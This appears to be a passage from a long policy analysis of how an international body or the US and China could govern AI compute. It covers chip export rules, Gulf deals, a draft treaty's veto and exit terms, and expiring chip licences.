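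Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they have decided whether to limit AI. They would find and record existing chips and require new ones to verify their location before they work. They would also restrict exports of chip-making machines and encourage small users to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. He describes the cost of these steps as relatively small.

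The argument is strongest on copied models and published algorithms, because governments cannot take either back. It is weaker on the chip supply chain, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay concentrated for some years. The lack of a clear deadline can be used to argue for or against acting now. If nobody can measure how close the point of no return is, nobody can show that it is near, and the case for acting now depends on the precautions having few drawbacks. They would have more drawbacks for a country that wanted its own chip industry, or for a university that preferred to own its computers.

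Governments could try to keep compute limits effective by lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve, monitoring smaller clusters, and restricting research that would make the limits useless. Barnett includes all three measures, and thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

At the highest rate of progress, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²² within a year, close to the level below which Scher and colleagues would require no approval. A limit that now affects companies with large data centres would then affect university departments and small firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that simply lowering thresholds to catch small but dangerous systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

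Restrictions on research would be just as hard to check, even though few people have the skills to do the restricted work. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate, and that governments may refuse to open secret programmes to inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research, rules for human researchers will matter much less.

The reply therefore gives the body much more power than a fixed ceiling would. The High Authority could fund research into coal and steel, but it could not stop an engineer from designing a better furnace or an oil burner that made coal unnecessary. A compute body that followed Barnett's plan would have to decide which ideas people could work on, and revise those decisions as the field changed. A medical researcher with a more efficient way to train models might need its permission even if she never used many chips.

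Encouraging small users to rent chips would add to this power. A company that owns its chips can keep using them after the body refuses it new ones, but one that rents can lose access the day its account closes. The body would need authority over cloud companies to cut off renters, and at first it might only want to catch illegal training runs.

Each extension would also make the body harder to run. It would have to inspect more places and settle more borderline cases, and more people with no interest in building dangerous AI would have a reason to oppose it. If it kept the ceiling unchanged to avoid these problems, its permissions would matter less every year, because developers could do more without one.

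## Can control over chips be turned into political concessions?

The United States has won concessions in return for AI chips, mainly from Gulf states that wanted many chips and could pay for them. Its two attempts to set general terms worldwide failed before any buyer had to meet them. An international body could attach similar conditions to its chip allocations, but it would lack much of what makes American conditions effective.

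### How American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, yet American officials can block their sale to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, does this by enforcing the "foreign direct product rule". The version in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covers a chip made abroad if the chip, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Chip factories depend heavily on American tools, so the rule covers almost every advanced chip TSMC makes.

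A seller of these chips needs a licence from BIS unless an exception applies. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it, which gives them something to bargain with.

### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

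| Tier | Examples | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | None for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 per country for 2025–2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

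Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal belong to NATO but were not in the top tier. CSIS suspects that Washington also judged how well each country could enforce its own export controls.

The cap for the middle tier was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. That equals 49,901 H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. OpenAI alone had so many chips at the end of 2025 that this is only about 3% of its total. India got the same cap as countries with a small fraction of its population. A country that used up its cap in 2025 could expect refusals until the end of 2027.

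This was close to a compute quota, but it had no fixed world total. A higher cap for India would not have lowered Brazil's.

Buyers could get chips beyond the cap in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for trusted status, which would let it acquire up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, those chips would not count towards the host country's cap either. To qualify, the company had to meet strict security standards, show that it was cutting supply ties with China and satisfy four US government departments.

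Governments could also double their country's cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with Washington. These arrangements would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clean energy has little to do with keeping chips away from China, so the higher cap did depend on conduct beyond how a country handled chips.

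The offer's value to a government would have depended on how many chips its country wanted. A country that bought 5,000 a year would never have reached the first cap of 50,000, so it would have had no reason to make concessions for a second 50,000. A country that wanted 80,000 could have bought another 30,000. If each of those was worth $5,000 more to its companies than it cost, the right to buy them was worth $150 million, which is not a lot in return for a say in national energy and trade policy.

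CSIS expected middle-tier countries to try to climb into the top tier first. If that failed, it thought some might buy from China and others might work together to build less advanced chips and models. The rule also controlled the weights of advanced models (the numbers that training produces) but exempted models whose weights anyone could download. CSIS thought this would push countries towards open models, where Chinese developers were strong.

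These forecasts were never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Kharon, a firm that sells compliance research, reported the department's complaint that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

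American companies had good reason to protest, because Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and the American software firm Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there. The cap therefore turned both buyers and sellers against the US government.

The rule remained part of federal regulations after the department announced the rule's withdrawal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) records the department's reply that it had only begun the rescission. The department formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

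### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to make separate deals. During the president's visit to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025, the two countries announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. Late that year the administration approved exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to the UAE, and the UAE's ambassador announced in May 2026 that the first had arrived.

Investment in the United States was one condition of the licences. The Commerce Department has confirmed that the UAE and Saudi Arabia both agreed to invest there. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the licences reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in the two countries.

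A matching condition adds less to the buyer's costs than the doubling Tom's Hardware claims, because a state that spends $5 billion at home and $5 billion in Texas owns both data centres. If the one in Texas earns 6% a year and the money could have earned 8% elsewhere, the condition costs the state $100 million a year.

Washington also got a close view of how the Emirates use the chips. In February 2026 G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, proposed to track its American chips cryptographically and verify who used them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs 2026) quotes the US official Jacob Helberg as saying this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters. Helberg also said the UAE had worked to address Washington's concerns about transactions involving China.

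The UAE's public response was enthusiastic compliance. "We are not hedging," its ambassador said in a speech quoted in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). An ambassador asking for more chips would say that anyway, but the tracking plan also suggests compliance.

In July 2026 Washington went further and let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the decision as a reward.

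A reward given afterwards is weak evidence of leverage. The UAE had its own reasons to oppose Iran, and nothing in these reports shows that Washington made chips conditional on its help. But other governments could see that the UAE got easier access to chips after supporting the war, and they may be more willing to help next time.

Under the most demanding condition, which is still unsettled, G42's licence-free access will end in April 2027 unless the company becomes American or the Commerce Department renews its approval. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or the UAE might have to sell a majority stake. G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale.

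Washington has leverage here because its permission expires. A supplier can ask little of a country that has already bought chips until that country wants more, but a country whose permission lapses every year or two has to earn it again. A compute body that wanted bargaining power would issue short-term allocations for the same reason.

It is hard to say how much of this the UAE did in return for chips. The country already had large investments in the United States and depends on it for security, and EnterpriseAM notes that the future of US military bases in the UAE is part of the same relationship. Some of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest might have gone to the United States anyway.

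### Sales to China

Washington has mainly tried to hold China back, but in December 2025 it agreed to let China buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the normal refusal of licences for certain chips with case-by-case review, which allowed officials to set terms.

By March 2026 the American security requirements had held up the shipments, and Reuters reported that the requirements might lead China not to buy at all. The sales also met opposition in the United States, where Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the buyers had ties to Chinese security services and that American firms were short of compute themselves.

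A buyer with alternatives is hard to bargain with, and China had some. It could use its own chips, although CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia. It could also rent computing power abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

China can also retaliate. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes how China tightened export controls on rare earth elements twice in 2025 and required licences even for foreign products that contain traces of them. The licence requirement copies the American chip rule's reach over foreign products. Any body that cut China's chip allocation would have to consider that electronics makers could lose minerals they need.

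In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted rented access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

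The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would divert the chips elsewhere. Preventing diversion only enforces the original restriction, so it is not political leverage on its own. But officials who decide on licences for Malaysia could later ask for concessions unrelated to diversion.

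### The draft rule of March 2026

Earlier in the year the Commerce Department had considered turning the Gulf deals into a rule for everyone, close allies included. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report based on a document its reporters had seen, sets out conditions that grew with the size of the order:

- Below 1,000 chips, a buyer could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
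- Up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give Washington assurances.
- Up to 200,000 chips, American export control officials might also visit the site.
- From 200,000 chips, officials were considering a requirement that the foreign country invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which draws on Bloomberg, describes the top tier as requiring both investment and security assurances and applying to a single company's chips in one country. Under either version, a French or British company planning a very large data centre would have needed its government to negotiate with Washington.

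Saif Khan, a former Biden official, said the rule could help stop smuggling to China. But because it applied everywhere, he worried that the administration meant to use it as "negotiation leverage with allies". The department replied that it wanted to formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements.

The department submitted the draft for review by other agencies on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. In CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, an official says it was only ever a draft, and a former official guesses that people in the administration disagreed about the rule's aims. The November 2026 rule did not revive the investment condition.

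| Case | What Washington asked for | What it obtained | How buyers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Aligned policy on export controls, clean energy and technology security, in return for a doubled cap | Nothing visible from the caps | Protest, alongside American chip sellers |
| Gulf agreements, from 2025 | Investment in the United States, secure data centres, distance from China | Investment pledges, chip tracking, help with Chinese transactions | Compliance and further bargaining |
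| Sales to China, from December 2025 | Security requirements on permitted chips | Unclear, as shipments had stalled by March 2026 | Home-grown chips and rented compute |
| Draft rule, 2026 | Investment or security guarantees for 200,000 chips or more | Nothing | The department withdrew it first |

Private deals with eager buyers won more concessions than general rules did. The Gulf states wanted so many chips that a refusal to sell would have ended their plans, whereas most countries under the Diffusion Rule could object to it together with Nvidia and Oracle.

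### Watching and cutting off

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this sort of power with their theory of weaponized interdependence. Networks for payments, data or components tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone gains from using the same ones. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

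Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

"Weaponized Interdependence" argues that a state that controls a hub also needs legal authority over the firms that run it and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The United States has both for chips, since Nvidia is an American company and the Bureau of Industry and Security has officials and inspectors, backed by criminal penalties.

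García-Herrero and Dutta give an example of the chokepoint effect from June 2026 that involved AI models rather than chips. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to American citizens. Anthropic could not build the controls in time and withdrew both models worldwide, so Americans lost access as well.

A quota body that could refuse chips would have a version of the chokepoint effect, which the High Authority had little of in practice. The High Authority did have a basis for the panopticon effect in its right to company data, but this did not enable it to stop the steel firms it knew were breaking its price rules.

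A compute body would learn more sensitive information. Its records might resemble those required by the Diffusion Rule. Buyers in allied countries would have had to certify that they would not pass chips on or rent them out for certain training, and file that certificate once their purchases reached the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s. The rule would also have required trusted companies to report the chips they installed and tell the authorities when they trained an advanced model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see all the training code and data for approved runs.

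The location and use of a country's AI chips matter to other countries' armed forces, whereas a steelworks' production figures mattered to its competitors. If the body's records showed that one member had moved 40,000 chips into a military data centre, that member's rivals would want to know, and the member would concede something to keep the move secret.

A body that used inspection secrets to win concessions would not last long, because governments would stop admitting its inspectors. The treaty would presumably impose a duty of secrecy like the High Authority's. A likelier danger is that officials would pass what they learned to their own governments, which would then hold the leverage. In the Emirates, chip tracking is meant from the start to inform American policymakers.

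Secrecy rules would not stop the body from using its own information to time refusals. With a full register, it would know which countries had ageing chips, which depended on a single supplier and which had a big project waiting for hardware, and so when a refusal would hurt most. The High Authority could work out roughly the same thing for a steelworks with ten days of coal in its yard, but it had no power of refusal to use.

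### Could an international body bargain as Washington does?

If the body had discretion over allocations, it could in principle do everything Washington has tried. It could offer a government more chips for signing an agreement, make allocations expire, or require inspections for allocations above a certain size. It could also do this by formula, as the Diffusion Rule did when it offered a doubled cap to any middle-tier government that accepted its terms. For example, a treaty might offer a 50% larger quota to every state that keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

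The body could be harder to hold out against than Washington. A country that dislikes American terms can wait for the next administration or turn to China. If the United States and China both belonged to the body and kept to its decisions, a country it refused would have no other seller. Washington also changed its terms several times between January 2025 and November 2026, which gave buyers good reason to delay. A treaty would be slower to change, so governments could trust the body's promises more and would gain less by waiting.

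Stable rules also make bargaining harder. The Commerce Department suspended the Diffusion Rule by press release and issued the November 2026 rule without the usual advance notice and comment. It could write a clause for one company and leave its meaning unclear. The High Authority could not act this way, because its treaty banned discrimination and the Court could annul a decision for "misuse of powers", meaning the use of a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. Under a similar rule, a state that lost chips because it refused to sign a border treaty would have a strong case.

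The members would also have to agree on what to ask for. Washington wanted investment in America, and the whole benefit went to America. An international body has no economy of its own, so if it demanded that Saudi Arabia build data centres abroad, its members would quarrel over which country should get them. Conditions on safety or inspection would be easier to agree on, because every member gains something from them, but they are close to the body's original purpose and would barely count as political leverage.

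The Gulf agreements also depended on more than chips. The UAE wanted American protection and good relations with the president, and the chips came as part of that, so it has to consider its whole relationship with Washington. A compute body would control only chips, and a government deciding whether to meet its demands would consider what it could lose in AI.

Countries that the body targets could also protect themselves. García-Herrero and Dutta recommend that countries other than the United States and China pool enough compute to keep essential services running if a supplier cuts them off. They accept that a pool would not end dependence, but it would let members negotiate to regain access instead of conceding immediately. If the body refused them new chips, members could share the ones they already had.

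The largest obstacle is that the body would not own the chips and would need the United States, Taiwan and other producing states to stop shipments on its behalf. Washington does not own the chips either, but it can prosecute American exporters, and its rules still apply to the chips abroad. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the American controls, and nothing suggests that Washington would give them up to join a treaty.

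A chip might therefore need permission from both the quota body and the US government. Suppose the body promised Brazil 20,000 more chips in return for a concession, and Brazil agreed. Nvidia would still need an American licence to ship them to a Brazilian company. If BIS refused, Brazil would have made the concession without getting the chips, and next time it would take its request to Washington first.

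## Could member states overrule, ignore or leave the body?

Under the most detailed proposal, only the United States and China could overrule the body, and either could do so alone. Any member could leave, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters. The body itself would be weak, but the United States and China could gain a lot of leverage over everyone else.

### How governments control a body they create

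Political scientists analyse the relationship between governments and international bodies with delegation theory, also called principal–agent theory. The principals, here the member governments, give a task to an agent because it has expertise they lack or because they don't trust each other to do it. The agent may have different goals from the governments and usually knows more about its own work than they do, so they keep some control over it. They write its mandate, appoint its head, vote on its proposals and set its budget, and they can threaten to leave.

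The body gains freedom when these controls are weak, or when the governments disagree about how to use them. But disagreement helps the body only if its decisions stand until somebody reverses them. Suppose the training ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, the United States wants 10²⁵ and China wants 10²³. If the body can change the ceiling and only a joint vote can reverse the change, it can choose any level between 10²³ and 10²⁵, because every such change brings the ceiling closer to what one government wants, and that government will refuse to reverse it. If either government can veto a change, the ceiling stays at 10²⁴, because any change moves it further from what one of them wants.

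A split among ministers could either block the High Authority or let it act alone. In 1959 a split kept it from imposing coal quotas, but in a shortage a split would have let it divide the coal itself.

### Who would control the Coalition Technical Body?

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would oversee the Coalition Technical Body, the staff that runs the agreement. At first the Council's only members would be the United States and China. They would have to agree before the Council could initiate action, but either could veto the technical body's decisions.

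| Means of control | High Authority | Coalition Technical Body |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Six governments chose eight of the nine members, for six years | The United States and China jointly appoint a director-general for four years, renewable once |
| Votes | Ministers had to assent to its strongest measures | Either power can veto any decision |
| Money | Its own levy on coal and steel firms | Contributions from the Executive Council's members, who also set the budget |
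| Penalties | It fined firms itself, but needed two-thirds of the ministers to punish a state for most breaches | The Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the rules, and members can also act alone |
| Changes to the treaty | Ratification by all six states, apart from limited adjustments | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Leaving | No exit clause in a fifty-year treaty | Twelve months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters |

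The budget alone would make the technical body dependent. If Washington disliked how the inspectors behaved, it could refuse to adopt next year's budget, and the body would have no levy to fall back on.

The Executive Council can recall the director-general, but presumably only by consensus, so one satisfied power could keep an unpopular director-general in office until the end of the term. Staying in office would not help the director-general much with policy, since the other power could still veto the body's decisions.

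The exception is that in an emergency the director-general can change the limits alone for thirty days, including the size of clusters that owners may keep unmonitored. Thirty days is a long time for AI developers, since a large cluster can finish the biggest permitted training run in little more than a day. But the draft doesn't make clear whether one country could veto an emergency change before the thirty days end.

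The two leading members could also ignore the rules more safely than others. Any member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at short notice. The host government must open the site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed by consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American data centre, and China of a Chinese one, while India would have no such power. The Council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the agreement, after which it could make the member give up chips or call for sanctions.

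Against the United States or China, the other members would have to rely on what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions. Any member with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, though it would normally have to try sanctions and similar measures first. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States could block a ruling against its own attack on a third country.

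Scher and colleagues reply that states already carry out such attacks in self-defence, and they cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Writing the practice down lets them limit it, so that an attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory. These limits are worth having, but they bind only countries that the Executive Council is willing to condemn.

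Miotti's draft treaty leaves its enforcement agency to later negotiations, so a state that wanted a weak agency, or none, would only have to prolong the talks.

### Two governments with leverage over everyone else

Under the draft agreement, inspectors from both countries must approve any larger training run. Either power can therefore credibly threaten to block a third country's run, but it cannot reliably promise permission because the other power could refuse.

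Washington and Beijing have less leverage over other countries when their demands conflict. Suppose an Indonesian company wants to train a language model. Washington's condition is that Indonesia stop buying Chinese telecoms equipment, and Beijing's is that it keep buying. Indonesia cannot satisfy both, so it has no reason to satisfy either. But if both powers want Indonesia to abandon its own chip industry, it has nobody else to turn to.

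The two powers could also trade favours. Washington might approve a training run in Pakistan if Beijing approved one in Japan. Countries would then need a patron in the Executive Council to get their permits. In return, the patron might ask for something unrelated to AI, such as a vote at the United Nations or a naval base.

Fear of retaliation would restrain the two powers somewhat. American developers need a Chinese inspector's signature too, so if Washington bullied one of China's friends, Beijing could hold up training in California. This protects countries that one of the two powers cares about, but it does little for the rest, which have no inspectors of their own and can't hold up anything in return.

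A small change to the voting rule would do more. If a training run that met the written conditions could go ahead unless both inspectors objected, one power could no longer threaten a third country by itself. But Washington and Beijing would then have to accept runs that one of them thought dangerous, including runs in the other's territory. They could keep the single veto over each other's runs and give it up for all other countries, but each would worry that its rival would move work to a friendly country.

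The two powers would also know more than other members. The technical body would have to pass them, unfiltered, everything it received or produced, including inspection results and the registers of chip clusters. Other members would have no such right. They could suggest amendments to the agreement, which the Executive Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. If the United States and China agreed on an amendment, it would take effect for everyone.

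A member that objected could leave, but only if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. During the year's notice, it would have to send its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s abroad to a place the Executive Council approved, or permanently disable them. After it left, there would be a presumption against selling it any AI chips, and members could still take Protective Actions against it.

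These terms would give the United States and China more leverage over members that stayed. A country whose chips are worth $10 billion a year to its economy will accept demands that cost it $3 billion a year rather than lose the chips. The same clause formally applies to the two powers, but each could defy it much more easily.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go beyond the precedents they found. They argue that one departure could start a race, since other countries might leave to keep up. They also cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, an easy exit would defeat the agreement's purpose. But the draft gives other members no vote, though it could do so and still have strict exit terms.

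### What middle powers and chip makers would gain or lose

Countries such as Britain, France, India and Brazil would gain the most if the danger is real, because they cannot stop an American or Chinese project on their own. They could keep buying chips and running existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and imposing economic sanctions on countries that these offers don't persuade.

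These countries would mainly lose a say, but they have bargaining power before they sign. By the draft's estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China paused together, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two powers would therefore need other countries fairly soon.

Middle powers could use this to ask for seats on the Executive Council. The draft leaves room for states with significant power or particular influence over AI development, and it lets the Council invite other members to its discussions without a vote. But it calls for few seats so that decisions stay quick, and every new seat adds another veto. If each member independently has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, two members will both agree 64% of the time and five will all agree 33% of the time. A larger Council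 would spread the two powers' leverage more widely, but the technical body would be able to do even less.

Majority voting would prevent any one state from vetoing a decision. The six coal and steel states normally needed four votes, including one from a large producer, so the smaller countries had influence without each having a veto. But it is hard to imagine the United States accepting a rule that let China, Brazil and France outvote it on its own data centres.

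Chip-producing countries would give up more. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go through, but the Executive Council would have to agree to every sale of chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML would need China's consent to ship a lithography machine to a factory in South Korea or Texas. The United States already restricts what China can buy, so this rule would mostly increase China's power.

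The draft sets no total for AI chips, but the Executive Council could limit how many the world made each year. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. If factories could make ten million chips and the Council allowed four million, someone would have to decide which factories cut production and who got the chips. The draft has no rule for either decision. This clause is the closest the draft comes to a compute quota, and it gives the power to the two governments rather than to the technical body.

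Taiwan would be in the hardest position, because China claims the island and would have a veto in the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

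If Taiwan agreed to something similar for chips, it would accept inspections and production limits without a vote of its own, and would rely on Washington to block any limit meant to hurt it. It would also need a special exemption to buy lithography machines, because the draft presumes that sellers may not supply anyone outside a member state. Its best chance to get that exemption would be before the agreement took effect, while both powers still needed TSMC's cooperation.

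### Quotas on paper and control of the chips

A quota alone leaves the chips under the control of the government that is supposed to obey it. If that government buys 20,000 chips too many, it can keep running them while the body finds out, persuades other members to act, and waits for the penalty to hurt.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff in AI laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to run unapproved training unnoticed. That would deter a government that wanted to cheat in secret, but one willing to cheat openly could expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

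Custody, in which someone other than the user holds the chips or can stop them working, would change this. Scher and colleagues list several versions, but their draft relies on milder deterrents and would mostly leave large data centres where they are, in private ownership. They do allow for remote switches that the Executive Council could use when it could not verify how a member was using its chips.

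| Arrangement | How someone stops a member that defies the body | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on paper | Other members agree on sanctions | The chips keep running |
| Resident inspectors | Other members agree on sanctions, but learn of the violation sooner | The chips keep running |
| Off-switch in the chips | Whoever controls the switch uses it | The chips keep running |
| Chips in a third country | The host cuts off access or confiscates them | The chips keep running |
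| Licence that expires | Whoever grants licences refuses to renew | The chips stop |

Expiring licences would make the body much harder to overrule, because a deadlock would hurt the country defying it. Suppose a country has 50,000 chips whose hardware locks need a new code every 90 days. If it defied the body, it would lose that computing capacity within three months, without a vote for sanctions or the use of force, unless it could break the locks or find a supplier outside the agreement. Under a quota without such locks, a deadlock over enforcement would let the country keep using its chips.

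Who benefits depends on who issues the codes. If the codes needed the consent of both members of the Executive Council, either could shut down any other country's AI industry by withholding consent. The technical body would be no more independent, and the two powers would have much more leverage than inspections give them. If the director-general alone issued the codes, the body could withstand pressure from any member, including the United States. The High Authority had no comparable power, because the coal it regulated belonged to the mines.

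Governments would have good reasons to refuse. A thief who stole the codes, or a director-general who abused them, could shut down services in dozens of countries at once. The codes could be split among five institutions so that any three could renew a licence and no single member could block it. Military data centres would still be a problem, because armed forces would not want foreign officials to be able to switch off their computers in wartime.

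Scher and colleagues also describe switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. In a crisis, each side might use its switch early for fear that the other would act first. An expiring licence reduces this risk a little, because it gives both sides until the expiry date to negotiate.

The hardware is not ready either. Scher and colleagues hope that, once the technology exists, engineers could retrofit chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, real custody would require guarded buildings, and the host country could seize the chips inside.

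### What would Washington and Beijing accept?

No agreement the United States and China made in the autumn of 2026 limits compute. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of frontier models. President Trump rejected the idea within days, arguing that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Amodei conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable.

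That weekend President Xi Jinping used a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi to promote a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries. The network offers Beijing influence without a treaty. A government that can download a capable Chinese model has less need to train its own, so it would have less to fear from a body that refused it permission to do so. China's offer would be less attractive if China joined a body that restricted what it could develop and share.

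Trump and Xi did agree on talks when they met in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments described an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next meeting was due by November.

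The channel still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. The experts VOA interviewed expected a system for notifying each other, rather than technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

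The talks had become slightly more ambitious by November. On the 10th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, but he warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, and probably in Miami in December.

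These steps resemble the start of a hypothetical sequence sketched by Scher and colleagues, in which the two governments open secure channels, then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. Limits on compute come only after that. The incident channel is one early part of that sequence, but a body that only relayed warnings would have no input to withhold.

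McGuire's explanation for the lack of progress suggests why a quota would be especially hard to agree on. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Washington expects to have 65% of the two countries' combined compute in ten years and Beijing expects to have 45%, any split gives at least one of them less than it expects. With 60% for the United States and 40% for China, each would get five percentage points less than it expects, so each would sign only if it valued the added safety more than those five points.

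A uniform training ceiling avoids the argument about shares, but it makes the country that is ahead give up its lead. A quota based on existing chips would protect that lead, so Washington might prefer one and Beijing would probably refuse.

A serious accident could lead both governments to give safety more weight. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Even then, neither government would be likely to let an independent body set its compute quota. A quota agreement that both would sign would probably give each a veto, much as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and either could use its veto to stop the body from using the quota against it.
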